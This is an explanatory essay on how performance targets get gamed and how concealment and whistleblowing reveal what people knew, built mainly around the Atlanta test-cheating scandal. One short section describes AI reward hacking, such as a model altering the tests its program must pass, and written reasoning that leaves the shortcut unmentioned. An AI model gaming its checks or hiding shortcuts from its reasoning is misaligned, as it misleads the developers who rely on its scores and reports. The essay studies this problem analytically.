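# Concealment and whistleblowing when targets are gamed: the Atlanta schools, the Phoenix VA hospital, Wells Fargo and AI systems

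## Targets, gaming and what hiding can show

A performance target is a number an organisation uses to judge people or systems, in place of a goal that is harder to measure. School officials count correct test answers as a measure of learning, and hospital managers count the days between a request and an appointment as a measure of prompt care. In the three American scandals described below, staff produced false figures to meet such targets. Teachers in Atlanta changed pupils' answer sheets, schedulers at the Phoenix hospital of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recorded false waiting times, and bankers at Wells Fargo opened accounts customers had not requested.

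At the Atlanta schools, the Phoenix VA hospital and Wells Fargo, some people hid what they were doing and some insiders reported it. The false figures alone don't show who knew that the number had stopped tracking the goal and who sincerely believed the number was the goal, but the hiding and the reporting can help show this. Researchers now ask a similar question about AI systems that they train to earn a high score.

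### How a number comes apart from its goal

Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!*, an article for management accountants, uses the example of an IT help desk. The company wants good technical support and judges its technicians by the number of tickets they close per shift. Some technicians respond by picking the easy tickets, leaving the hard ones in the queue, sometimes for weeks. Every ticket in the count is real, but the count goes up while anyone with a difficult problem gets worse service than before.

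The count measures speed, which is one part of good support, but misses others, such as how hard the problem was. It may still be a fair guide to the overall quality of support while nothing depends on it. Once pay or praise depends on it, technicians have a reason to shift effort from what it misses to what it measures, which makes it a worse guide. This is an example of Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell: the more heavily people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

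Gaming means raising the measured number in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. It takes two forms. In reporting distortion, someone misreports the raw data, for instance by logging a ticket that never existed. In operational distortion, the data are accurate but the work itself has changed, as with the technicians who pick easy tickets. Reporting distortion is stronger evidence that the person knew they were gaming the number, because it is hard to invent a ticket unknowingly, while a technician who works through forty easy tickets may honestly believe the day was productive.

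### Sincere metric fixation and cynical gaming

That technician may be a case of sincere metric fixation, which means treating the number as the goal without noticing that raising it no longer serves the goal. Cynical gaming means raising the number while knowing that the goal is not benefiting. The two can look identical from outside, since a sincere technician and a cynical one leave the same tickets in the queue.

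Accounting researchers call the sincere version surrogation, a term from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012). Managers who surrogate lose sight of the fact that a measure is an imperfect proxy for something intangible, such as a strategy, and act as though it were the thing itself. The researchers expected pay to make this worse. In two experiments, they based managers' pay on either a single measure of a strategic aim or several measures of the same aim, and surrogation was more common with the single measure. They explained this using attribute substitution, a theory from psychology that people faced with a hard judgment tend to make an easier one in its place without noticing. Paying managers on one measure makes that substitution very easy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that managers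 who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less, while merely deliberating about it did not have that effect.

Experiments of this type mostly observe choices and infer beliefs, a weakness that matters when using them to interpret the scandals. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), eighty online workers played the manager of a city water plant and chose among nine treatment plans. All the plans kept water quality within the acceptable range, but cutting costs could harm it. Half the workers received fixed pay and half received a fifth of the plant's savings. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 under fixed pay and 6.98 under the bonus. But a worker who understood that the water would get worse, and wanted the bonus, would have chosen the same plan. Akinyele accepts that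 surrogation may be conscious or subconscious. By the definitions above, conscious surrogation is cynical gaming, and the experiment cannot separate it from the subconscious kind.

A chess experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, described in Strategic Finance, comes closer to measuring what people believe. Chess has a simple measure of who is ahead, the material count (the pieces left on the board), and a better one, the engine score, which also accounts for the pieces' positions. Experienced players looked at ten boards in each of three phases and bet on whether white or black would win. In the first and third phases they bet for themselves, and in the second they bet on behalf of a boss. The boss split a bonus among four employees and saw their bets and the material count, but not the board, the engine score or the result. All the players wrote a few sentences explaining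 each bet, but only half knew that the boss would read them.

Some boards favoured one side because of extra pieces, others because of position. In one pair of boards the engine scores were 4.34 and 4.36, so an experienced player should have bet about the same on both, although the material count was 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on boards with a material advantage minus the average bet on boards with a positional one. Among players whose explanations stayed private, the bias grew when they had a boss to impress and persisted in the third phase, when they had nobody to impress and the skewed bets hurt the players themselves. Players who could explain themselves to the boss showed neither effect.

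Bentley interprets the leftover bias as surrogation, meaning that the players had come to believe in the distortion they were practising. Habit might explain some of it. Either way, the result suggests that people can start out distorting knowingly and later come to do it sincerely. If so, whether they knew may depend on when in the scheme we ask about, and hiding something in the first year is poor evidence of what the same person believed in the fifth.

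### Four things a person may know

"They knew" can also mean several things. A person who games a target may know that the figure is false, that they are breaking a rule, that they are harming the goal, or that others would object. These kinds of knowledge often go together, so it is easy to prove one and assume the rest.

At a help desk, these can occur separately. A technician who forgot to log the afternoon's tickets and invents closing times knows that the figures are false, but may correctly believe that no customer is worse off. One who picks easy tickets may know that customers with hard problems suffer, even though every figure is accurate and no rule forbids the practice. Another spends three hours on a hard problem, despite a rule that allows thirty minutes per ticket, and disguises this in the log. That technician knows that this breaks a rule and that the supervisor would object,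 and hides the work to serve the goal.

Concealment means steps that keep a particular person or body from learning what someone did. The definition includes the audience because people rarely hide something from everyone. Staff may hide a practice from an auditor but discuss it freely with colleagues, or with the manager who ordered it. Concealment is the most direct evidence of the last of the four kinds of knowledge, that the person expected some particular audience to object. It is weaker evidence that the person thought the objection justified, and weaker still that they saw harm to pupils, patients or customers.

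The falsity of the figure is a partial exception. Someone who replaces a true figure with a false one and then hides the true one has had both figures. A clerk who misunderstands how the organisation defines the figure may still enter wrong numbers in good faith. Hiding the true figure counts against that explanation, since a clerk who thinks the entry is correct has little reason to hide anything.

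### From hiding to knowing

How much should an act of hiding change an investigator's mind? It depends on a comparison between how often people who know hide and how often people who do not know hide. The likelihood ratio expresses it:

P(hides | knows) / P(hides | does not know)

The bar means "given that", and "knows" has to refer to one definite thing, such as that the goal is not benefiting. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

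The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given employee knew, and that 60% of knowing employees and 10% of sincere ones hide what they do. The ratio is 60/10, or 6, so an employee who hid is six times as likely to have known as not, a probability of 86%. For an employee who acted openly, the ratio is 40/90, which lowers the probability to 31%. Openness counts in the employee's favour but doesn't prove sincerity, since 40% of knowing employees also act openly, perhaps because everyone around them does the same.

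If 40% of the sincere employees also hide, out of fear or on orders, the ratio drops to 60/40, and hiding raises the probability only to 60%. The guilty behave as before, but the evidence is weaker because more innocent people would have produced it. An investigator therefore needs to learn what the workplace was like for people who believed they were doing nothing wrong. If supervisors told staff to keep a worksheet away from auditors, a clerk's secrecy about it is better evidence about the supervisors than about the clerk.

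The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one employee in ten knew to begin with, the same ratio of 6 raises the probability to 40%, and most of the people who hid would still be sincere. Two independent acts of hiding, each with a ratio of 6, would turn even starting odds into 36 to 1, or 97%. But if a single order explains both acts, the second adds almost nothing.

Apparent openness is much weaker evidence than real openness, because investigators see only the hiding that failed. Suppose they discover half of all hiding, among the knowing and the sincere alike. Hiding that they find still has a ratio of 6 (30% against 5%). Finding none has a ratio of 70/95, which lowers the probability from 50% to 42%, while real openness would lower it to 31%.

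Nobody has measured these percentages for a real school district or bank. The formula is useful mainly because anyone who uses it has to estimate how likely an innocent person would be to cover something up. People who discover a cover-up tend to ask only how likely a guilty person would be to do it.

### Consciousness of guilt

Courts have long dealt with this inference as "consciousness of guilt", the idea that hiding, lying or destroying evidence suggests a person knew they had done wrong. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Consciousness of Guilt* (2024), a model instruction for judges to read to jurors, covers flight, false statements, false names, tampering with evidence and the intimidation or bribery of witnesses. Jurors first decide whether the prosecution has proved the conduct, then whether the conduct indicates feelings of guilt, and then whether those feelings tend to show guilt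 of the offence charged. The judge also reminds them that "there may be numerous reasons why an innocent person might do such things", and that innocent people sometimes feel guilty. Such evidence is never enough to convict on its own.

Maryland's highest court counts four inferences between concealing evidence and actual guilt. In *Rainey v. State*, a murder case in which the defendant cut off his shoulder-length dreadlocks after the killing, Hotten (2022) wrote that a judge may instruct a jury on concealment only if "some evidence" supports the chain of inferences. In an office, the inference most likely to fail is the one from feeling guilty to feeling guilty about the matter under investigation. An employee may shred a file to hide a broken rule or an embarrassing mistake without knowing that the goal behind the target has suffered. *Consciousness of Guilt*, from the evidence guide of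 the New York State Unified Court System, cites an arson case in which the defendant made false statements about efforts to help others. The guide lists these statements among its examples that do not support an inference of guilt, because an innocent person might have said the same from "a misguided desire to gain praise and possibly save his job".

Some courts prefer that judges not raise the subject at all. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Efforts to suppress evidence* (2025) contains an instruction much like the one in Massachusetts, but in an accompanying note the court tells judges not to give it.

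The best-known caution comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). At about six in the morning, federal narcotics agents went to a laundry in San Francisco. One of them rang the bell and told the owner, James Wah Toy, that he had come for his laundry. Toy told him to come back at eight and began to close the door. The agent then showed his badge, and Toy slammed the door and ran to the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping. The government argued that his flight confirmed a vague tip from an untested informant. The Court disagreed because, after the agent's ruse, Toy's flight showed guilty knowledge no more clearly than a natural wish to keep out an apparent intruder. It added that a contrary ruling would let officers turn a vague suspicion into grounds for arrest by provoking ambiguous conduct.

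In a footnote, the justices said they had consistently doubted the value of flight as evidence of guilt at trial. They quoted *Alberty v. United States*, an 1896 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court called it misleading to tell jurors that flight is a silent admission. Innocent people also run, because they fear arrest or do not want to be witnesses. The justices also quoted a lower court: "One motive is about as likely as another." In the terms used above, that is a likelihood ratio of one, so flight should not change anyone's estimate of whether the defendant is guilty.

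The caution about flight applies only partly to false records. Toy had seconds to react to a stranger at his door. Someone who alters records week after week has time to think and has to know the original entries. Panic therefore explains less of that conduct, but fear of losing one's job or an order from a superior can still explain just as much.

In Massachusetts, generally only a defendant's own words and acts can show that defendant's consciousness of guilt, so a subordinate's shredding of documents does not by itself show what the boss knew. The exception is for partners in a joint venture, whose acts count against one another if they took place during the venture and furthered it.

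### What a whistleblower's report adds

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An observer of concealment has to infer a state of mind from conduct, whereas a whistleblower states what they believe, usually with details that can be checked. The notes to the Massachusetts instruction make a related distinction between consciousness of guilt and "incriminating knowledge", meaning details of a crime that only the perpetrator would have. A clerk who describes which entries changed, and on which day, shows knowledge through the content of the report, whatever the motive for writing it.

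A report's date also shows that the writer knew about the problem by then. Even a recipient who ignored or disbelieved the report can no longer say that nobody raised it, and what the recipient did next becomes evidence too.

A report is less direct evidence of what other people knew. When a whistleblower writes that "management knew", this may rest on a conversation the writer took part in, or it may be an inference from management's behaviour, which is open to the doubts set out above. A second holding in *Wong Sun* is relevant here. Once the U.S. Supreme Court had excluded the evidence that came from the unlawful arrest, the remaining evidence against Toy was his own unsigned statement and that of his codefendant, Wong Sun. The Court held that a confession needs outside corroboration and that a statement one partner makes after arrest may not be used against another, and it set aside Toy's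 conviction. Its reasons for distrusting uncorroborated confessions included the self-interest of accomplices, the malice of enemies and the strain of being under suspicion. A workplace complaint does not have to meet the standards of a criminal trial, but its writer may also have a grudge or a reason to play down their own part in the wrongdoing.

An employee's silence shows very little about whether they knew of gaming. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of employees who know of gaming report it, and that 0.1% of those who do not know file a mistaken report. If the odds that an employee knew start out even, a report raises the probability to 98%, while silence lowers it only to 49%. Where reporting is rare and risky, a whole staff may stay silent whether nearly all of them know or almost none do.

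### Reward hacking and written reasoning

AI developers train many systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score serves as the performance target. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well in training or testing through a shortcut its designers did not intend. For example, a system asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might alter the tests. Many of the systems at issue are language models, which often write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not mention the shortcut, which raises the problem of the silent employee again, with the added difficulty that it is unclear what it means for a language model to "know" something.

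## Atlanta's Parks Middle School: changing answer sheets in secret

Each spring, pupils in grades one to eight at Georgia's public schools took the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT), a multiple-choice exam in reading, English and maths, with science and social studies added from third grade. A pupil's score in each subject was rated as not meeting, meeting or exceeding the state's standards. The results helped determine whether a school had made "adequate yearly progress" under the federal No Child Left Behind Act. A school that fell short in the same subject two years running went on the state's "Needs Improvement" list.

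In August 2010 Georgia's governor appointed three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, to find out whether staff in Atlanta had tampered with the 2009 CRCT. They conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Their 2011 report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, found that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools examined. It identified 178 educators as involved, 82 of whom confessed. Parks Middle School, in a poor neighbourhood south of downtown, had the highest share of suspicious classes in Georgia. Seven of its teachers confessed and described what they had hidden and from whom.

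### Targets that rose every year

To meet the federal standard, a school had to move pupils from the bottom band to the middle one. Beverly Hall, who became Atlanta's superintendent in 1999, added district targets that also required schools to move pupils from the middle band to the top. Each year the administration set percentage targets for every school and grade. A school might have to raise the share of pupils exceeding the maths standard by 3% and cut the share not meeting it by 2%, so each teacher knew exactly how many children had to change bands.

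Teachers complained about the baseline because administrators based the fourth-grade target on the previous year's fourth-graders, so a weak class that followed a strong one faced a high target. Low-scoring schools had to improve by more than high-scoring ones. A school that hit its target got a higher one the next year, whether or not its scores were real.

Suppose that 50% of a school's fourth-graders can pass maths and staff alter enough answer sheets to report 60%. If the target rises to 63% the next year and 66% the year after, and the new classes are no better, staff have to falsify 13 percentage points and then 16. Wilson and colleagues found that cheating compounded like this across the district. Middle schools also received pupils whose elementary school scores had been inflated. A maths teacher at Parks who refused to cheat said that children arrived from its three feeder schools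 with good CRCT results and then scored at a first-grade level on an entry test. In 2009 the state flagged more than two thirds of the classes at each of those three schools for suspicious erasures.

A school that met 70% of its targets earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000 for every employee, including bus drivers. The investigators thought the bonuses did little to encourage cheating and that fear was a much stronger motive. Hall said she would replace principals who did not meet targets within three years, and she replaced 90% of them during her tenure. Principals in turn pressured teachers with bad evaluations and "professional development plans", which teachers understood as a step towards dismissal. At the district's annual celebration in the Georgia Dome, a football stadium, staff from successful schools sat on the floor and everyone else sat in the highest seats. One elementary school principal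 made a teacher whose pupils had scored badly crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

### How the cheating at Parks worked

The way the test was run made tampering possible. A school received its booklets several days before testing began, and testing took up to nine days. From third grade on, pupils answered in pencil on a separate sheet that a machine would later scan. One staff member, the testing coordinator, was in charge of all this material.

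Christopher Waller became principal of Parks in 2005. According to Damany Lewis, a maths teacher, Waller asked him before the 2006 test whether he could "get into something undetected". A few days later Lewis found Waller in the main office with the test booklets. Waller looked at him and then at the booklets, and Lewis understood what he wanted. Lewis cut the plastic wrapping with a razor blade, photocopied the test for each grade and melted the plastic shut again with a lighter. He left copies in two colleagues' cars, and teachers used copies like these to give pupils the answers.

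Once the pupils had handed in their sheets, Lewis spent one to two hours a day erasing wrong answers and filling in right ones. He had one helper in 2006, and by 2009 he could name six other people in the room. Waller or one of two senior colleagues would come to a teacher's classroom and say it was "time to go", and the teacher knew where to go. One afternoon two staff members brought in a blue cooler and carried the sixth-grade tests away in it.

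The testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so Waller made sure he was elsewhere. In 2009 Waller took him out for a "retirement lunch". In another year Waller held an after-school dance at short notice, which gave the teachers an excuse to stay late. In 2007 the coordinator noticed that things in his office had moved and became angry. From then on, Lewis took the tests to the room next door to alter them. He first marked where they had been or photographed the office, so he could put everything back in the same place. Another teacher saw him taking these photographs in 2009.

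It is hard to think of a reason why an honest teacher would photograph a colleague's office before moving the test papers, so the photographs are very strong evidence that the group expected the coordinator to object. The precautions at Parks became more careful over the years, and in the fourth year of cheating the people involved still regarded the erasing as something to hide. This suggests that, unlike Bentley's chess players, who seem to have drifted from knowing distortion into sincere belief, they continued to know that they were cheating.

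They also worried about people other than the coordinator. In 2009 the teachers in his office did not answer when a colleague knocked, because she had not taken part before. One man who had cheated in 2008 did not change any sheets that day because he thought there were too many people in the room and did not trust them all. But Waller celebrated the scores openly. On the way to the Georgia Dome, he gave one teacher $1,000 in cash in front of the other teachers because her class had the school's highest pass rate.

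Waller seems to have taken care not to handle the answer sheets. Teachers remembered him walking past their classrooms saying he needed "the numbers", and standing outside the door while they erased. One said he told her, "I don't get no tests, my hands are clean." Another recalled him reaching into a basket of tests and a colleague telling him not to touch them. In a phone call monitored by investigators, Waller told one of the teachers, "If you didn't erase yourself, you have nothing to worry about." If these recollections are right, he had thought about how an investigator would assign blame and believed it would fall on whoever did the erasing. He would have had no reason to think about this if he had believed the scores were real.

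Under oath, Waller said he was not aware of anyone erasing answers. He told the investigators that he was too wealthy to compromise his integrity for a salary of about $100,000, and that he was a Methodist minister. He suggested that any cheating had probably happened at the centre where schools sent their completed tests. He also said that only the testing coordinator had a key to the room where Parks kept its tests. No other witness implicated the coordinator, and the investigators concluded that the coordinator had not known about the cheating.

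### Gideons, where the coordinator took part

Teachers at Gideons Elementary, one of the schools that fed Parks, said that the testing coordinator gave them the pupils' answer sheets along with answer keys written on transparent plastic. One teacher received nineteen transparencies, one for each version of the test. Veteran teachers changed the answers of a new teacher's pupils themselves until they trusted that teacher enough to suggest visiting the coordinator to "check your tests", which meant changing the answers. One group took the sheets to a teacher's home for a weekend "changing party". Wilson and colleagues traced the scheme back to 2001 and called it an open secret in the school.

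The clearest attempts at concealment that witnesses described at Gideons came after outsiders began asking questions. One teacher testified that the principal told a group of them to say they didn't know anything and "just stick to the story and it will all go away". The teacher answered that he could not lie to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, the state agency conducting the interviews. The principal replied that the agents knew nothing and were only searching. In a monitored call, the coordinator said the transparencies were gone and she could pass them off as teaching aids. The principal admitted knowing about the cheating and doing nothing to stop it, but denied ordering it or telling anyone to keep quiet.

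A story agreed after an investigation starts is weaker evidence of what people believed while they were cheating than the photographs at Parks, because someone who sees a practice as routine may still lie about it to state agents. The phrase "check your tests" is also better evidence than such a story, because teachers used it at the time. Staff at Venetian Hills Elementary similarly said they would "clean up" or "look over" the tests, and a secretary at Kennedy Middle School said that a certain percentage needed to be made right. Such phrases kept the instruction deniable, and they may also have let the speakers avoid saying what they were doing.

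At Venetian Hills, a small group locked themselves into a windowless office every afternoon of the testing period. The testing coordinator said the principal erased answers in her own office and wore gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints. One teacher testified that she felt she had to join the group but did not want to cheat, so she sat in the locked office and pretended to erase. She had an obvious motive for saying so, and the investigators counted her among those who cheated. If she was telling the truth, she was hiding from the rest of the group that she wasn't cheating, and anyone who saw her go in would have wrongly assumed that she was.

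Staff were less careful to hide the changes from the children. A fifth-grader at Venetian Hills told his teacher that his answers from the day before had changed, and pupils at Kennedy raised their hands to report the same thing.

### Counting erasures

Confessions came only from people willing to talk, but the statistical evidence covers every public elementary and middle school in Georgia. For the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Statewide Analysis* (2010), the state's test contractor, CTB McGraw-Hill, scanned the 2009 answer sheets for questions where one answer had been erased and another marked. Software then sorted the changes into wrong-to-wrong, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right. As a check, people examined 19,487 papers from 17 schools and confirmed over 96% of the changes. When the special investigators later counted by hand, they found more erasures than the scanner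 had, because its settings excluded some lighter marks.

Most pupils make few such changes. In eighth-grade maths the state average was 1.54 wrong-to-right erasures per pupil, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils vary around the average) of 2.14. CTB calculated the average for each class and flagged the class if

m > μ + 3σ/√n

Here m is the class average, μ is the state average, σ is the state standard deviation and n is the number of pupils in the class. The formula divides σ by √n because averages vary less by chance in large classes than in small ones. For an eighth-grade maths class of 25, σ/√n is 2.14/5, or 0.43, and the threshold is 1.54 + 1.28, or 2.82 erasures per pupil.

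The state flagged 51 classes at Parks, or 89.5% of the total, counting each subject separately. Their wrong-to-right erasures averaged 11.9 adjusted standard deviations above the state norm, which would mean more than six per pupil in the class of 25 just described. One class at Gideons was 53 standard deviations above the norm.

The 2011 report puts the chance of a class being three standard deviations from the mean by coincidence at 1 in 370, five at 1 in 1.7 million and seven at 1 in 390 billion. The 1 in 370 figure includes unusually low classes as well as unusually high ones. Only the high ones are flagged, so the right figure is about 1 in 740. In line with this, the Governor's Office of Student Achievement gave the rate expected by chance as less than 0.15% in a press release.

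The larger problem is that all these odds treat each class as a random sample of Georgia's pupils and assume that its average follows a bell curve. But pupils in a class share a teacher, who may urge all of them to go back over their work. The counts are also very lopsided, since most pupils have one wrong-to-right erasure or none and a few have dozens. Caveon, a test-security firm that analysed Atlanta's data for a commission set up by the school board, points out that a pupil who loses their place on the answer sheet and then corrects the mistake produces a long run of erasures. In an eighth-grade reading class of 20, the threshold is about 37 wrong-to-right erasures in total, compared with a normal 18, so one pupil who moved about twenty answers could push an otherwise ordinary class over it.

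The same assumption weakens some of the report's more striking comparisons. Many Atlanta teachers had high counts in reading, English and maths alike. Gregory Cizek, the testing expert the investigators hired, compared the chance of this to filling the Georgia Dome with people who were all seven feet tall. That would be fair if the three results were independent, but a teacher who always told pupils to check their answers would raise all three counts.

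CTB warned that a flag did not necessarily imply cheating and should prompt a search for other evidence. Georgia later raised the threshold for flagging a school. According to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Classroom-Level Data Element Detail*, its audit of 2018 results used the same formula for elementary and middle schools but left out classes with fewer than eight pupils. It flagged a school only if at least 5% of its classes were four standard deviations above the state average or a single class was seven above.

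A comparison with the rest of Georgia is more convincing than the odds, because it does not assume a bell curve. In every district, some pupils lose their place and some teachers encourage checking. If such things could often push more than a fifth of a school's classes over the threshold, it would have happened at many schools outside Atlanta. Wilson and colleagues counted 54 such schools among roughly 1,800 elsewhere in the state (3%), compared with 52 out of 90 in Atlanta (58%).

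Erasure counts cannot show who changed the answers. At Gideons, veteran teachers altered the sheets of other teachers' pupils, so a flagged class might belong to a teacher who had done nothing. The counts also miss cheating in which pupils learn the answers in advance, because those pupils mark them correctly the first time. Staff at Parks altered answer sheets and also helped pupils learn answers in advance.

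The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report for the SBOE 5th Grade 2008 CRCT Retests* (2009) followed the later results of pupils from four Georgia schools with suspicious retest scores, one of them in Atlanta. At the Atlanta school, 87.5% of these pupils passed the fifth-grade maths retest in summer 2008, and 41.7% passed the sixth-grade test the following spring. Harder material may explain part of the fall, but a drop of that size fits with retest scores that were too high.

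### What changed in 2010

The state released its erasure results in February 2010, about two months before the next CRCT. Its plan called for state monitors at every school where it had flagged at least 25% of classes, and random spot checks where it had flagged 11% to 24%. Districts were to rotate teachers during testing at both groups of schools. The *2010 CRCT Analysis* (2011), from the Governor's Office of Student Achievement, then applied the same method to the new answer sheets.

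| School | Classes flagged in 2009 | Classes flagged in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks Middle | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Gideons Elementary | 88.4% | 25.0% |
| Venetian Hills Elementary | 75.4% | 1.5% |
| Cook Elementary | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| BEST Academy | 3.9% | 19.4% |

When the investigators asked principals to explain the falls, many said that news coverage had made some pupils afraid to erase. Children had heard adults talking about suspicious erasures, and a few principals remembered a pupil or parent asking whether erasing was still allowed. But no principal offered proof that pupils had erased less, and most confirmed that teachers still encouraged pupils to erase when they needed to. The investigators accepted that nervous pupils might account for some of the drop at a few schools, but did not think this could explain the fall of 85 percentage points at Parks, where teachers had confessed to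 doing the erasing themselves.

The results at Cook and BEST are harder to explain by pupils' fear of erasing. The investigators had found direct evidence that Cook's principal coordinated cheating there in 2009. In 2010 the district moved this principal to BEST Academy, which had no state monitors because its 2009 results had raised no concern. The share of flagged classes rose about fivefold at BEST but fell to 5% at Cook, which had monitors and a different principal. Pupils at both schools were exposed to the same news coverage, so fear of erasing should have moved the two figures in the same direction.

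This evidence covers only one principal and two schools, and Wilson and colleagues hedged their conclusion with "apparently" and "perhaps". Percentages also change a little from year to year without cheating. At Morris Brandon Elementary, where the investigators found no cheating, the figure rose from 1% to 4.3%, though the rise at BEST was nearly five times as large.

Staff would have found it difficult to spend two hours altering answer sheets with a state monitor in the building, whatever they thought of the practice. The fall at the monitored schools therefore confirms that the cheating needed privacy, but it is weak evidence of what staff believed. The best evidence of what the people who cheated thought is their own testimony.

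### What the teachers thought they were doing

The teachers who changed answers plainly knew the scores were false. They also knew they were breaking the rules, since everyone who gave the test was trained in the procedure and forbidden to depart from it. It is less clear what they thought about the goal behind the test.

Most of those who confessed talked about pressure. One Parks teacher said she felt her "back was up against a wall". Another said people were afraid of Waller because he punished those who did not do as he asked. The testing coordinator at Venetian Hills said her colleagues were not bad people and had acted out of fear for their jobs. These accounts call for some caution because the governor had said that teachers who testified honestly should not face prosecution, which gave those confessing a strong reason to stress that the orders came from above. Still, teachers at different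 schools gave similar accounts, and the district did replace most of its principals. Two Parks teachers who refused to take part also said that Waller excluded one of them from meetings and denied the other a promotion.

At Kennedy Middle School one teacher gave a more personal reason. When colleagues asked her to stay late and help change answers, she said she would have to think about it because she knew it was wrong. She wanted to talk it over with her husband but did not, because she knew he would tell her not to do it. She was fond of the principal, who was "like a son to her", and wanted to help him. She and two others worked until about eleven at night, and she was ashamed afterwards. Her husband had no power to punish her, and she avoided asking him because she expected him to be right, so hiding the decision from him is better evidence of a guilty conscience than hiding it from an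 inspector would be.

Other teachers seem to have regarded changing answers as a remedy for low scores, to be used when necessary. Two teachers at Gideons said they had accepted the answer keys but did not use them, because their pupils had done well. The state had flagged none of the first teacher's classes, which fits her account. But it had flagged all of the second teacher's classes, one of them at 9.6 standard deviations above the norm, and she could not explain why.

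The constant talk of "data" throughout the district is poor evidence of sincere metric fixation, even though the investigators concluded that meeting targets had become more important than academic progress. Sarah Torian's *Beating the Odds at Atlanta's Parks Middle School*, a profile attached to the investigators' report, celebrates a rise in the share of eighth-graders meeting the maths standard from 24% to 86% in one year. In it, Waller explains that a school can use data to see where it stands, and Lewis praises the advice the school has received. By his own account, Lewis had been altering that data since 2006. A teacher who refused to cheat said that Waller had asked her to help make him look good, which suggests that he valued the scores for how they looked to others.

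Several of the people who changed answers had also seen that the scores did not reflect what pupils had learned. One Parks teacher who confessed said he had taught pupils who could not read but had scored very high on the reading test. A teacher at Venetian Hills had noticed the same thing over the years and suspected cheating before anyone asked her to take part. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported that a pupil at Perkerson Elementary sat under a desk, filled in answers at random and passed.

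In such a system, a teacher could reasonably conclude that the scores were worthless before anyone at Parks touched them. Children arrived with inflated results from elementary school, Waller expected them to do equally well, and administrators who enforced the targets admitted to the investigators that the targets were unreasonable. A teacher who thought the scores were worthless might change answers for unselfish reasons, seeing it as a harmless way to protect the school and the people in it. This would still be cynical gaming, because the teacher would know that a higher score did not help the pupils. In the confessions from Parks, staff described pressure but did not offer this defence, so it is unknown how many teachers believed it.

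The cheating also harmed pupils. Even if the scores measured learning badly, schools used them to decide which children needed help. The investigators found that some Atlanta pupils lost special educational assistance because their falsified results were too high.

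## Atlanta's district office: punished reports, altered records and the trial

Atlanta's district office had a written warning about Parks Middle School months before staff there first altered CRCT answers. In January 2006 Beverly Hall, the superintendent, received an unsigned letter from a teacher at Parks, who wrote that Waller was trying to "intimidate and coerce" teachers into cheating on that spring's test. A teachers' union had already complained about the school in December, and the same teacher sent another complaint. The last volume of the report by Wilson and colleagues examines who knew about the cheating, and much of it concerns how the district handled such complaints.

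### Reginal Dukes's investigation of Parks

The teacher's second complaint was about a sheet of tips for the eighth-grade writing exam. Item seven asked pupils to think of a rule they considered unfair, and the exam asked them to think of an unfair law. The district hired Reginal Dukes, a retired police officer, to look into the complaints. Thirteen pupils told him they knew the sheet, and most said teachers had told them to practise item seven. In May 2006 he reported that staff had coached pupils on the exam's topic. He also found that staff had manipulated grades and attendance records and misallocated money from an after-school tutoring programme.

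Dukes said he presented his findings to Hall, her deputy, Kathy Augustine, and the head of human resources, Millicent Few. By his account, Hall did not open the copy of the report he handed her, and asked whether he had "any direct proof" of cheating or a confession. He had no confession, but he told the group that whoever wrote the tips must have looked inside a test booklet. Only Waller and one other person had access to the booklets.

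Hall, Augustine and Few denied attending the meeting. Dukes's billing records list a meeting at headquarters on 10 May 2006 with Hall, Few and Michael Pitts, the director in charge of schools in that part of the city. They do not list Augustine, whom Dukes remembered as "in and out" of the room. The official who had hired Dukes remembered Few being at the meeting, but not Hall. So the meeting very probably happened, but the only evidence that Hall was there comes from Dukes and his own records. The investigators disclosed in a footnote that one of their law firms had once represented Dukes.

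Whether Hall was in the room may not matter much, because she told the investigators that her staff would have informed her anyway. Few and Augustine agreed that they would have told her if they had been there. The district stopped using the company that ran the tutoring, in which Waller had a financial interest, so someone in authority had understood enough of Dukes's findings to act on that interest. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that anyone acted on the cheating.

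Eighth-grade maths results at Parks then jumped in a single year. Hall said that gains of this size would have made her suspicious if she had known of an earlier breach of test security, but she held up Parks as a model for the district. She used this in her defence, asking in sworn testimony how she could have gone along with praise for Waller if she had ever had such a conversation. A 2011 Courthouse News article on the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal* page quotes the testimony. Her argument assumes that a superintendent who knew would have stopped praising him, but one who knew and wanted to keep the scores would have praised him too.

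By 2009 the district could not find Dukes's reports and had to ask him for copies. While looking for them, he discovered that the district had never paid him. On 23 May 2011 the state investigators subpoenaed all records of his inquiry. The next day Few asked her assistant to "close out" the five-year-old case, and the assistant wrote a note closing it, though neither had read Dukes's report.

### What happened to people who reported cheating

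Waller told the teacher who had written the two complaints that he was going to "get rid" of her. The district transferred her at the end of the school year and later dismissed her. Two colleagues who had supported her account to Dukes also lost their places at Parks. Waller spoke openly of their departure in the profile that praised the school's use of data, explaining that "we had to get some people off the bus first". A reader who knew nothing of the complaints would have taken this for ordinary management.

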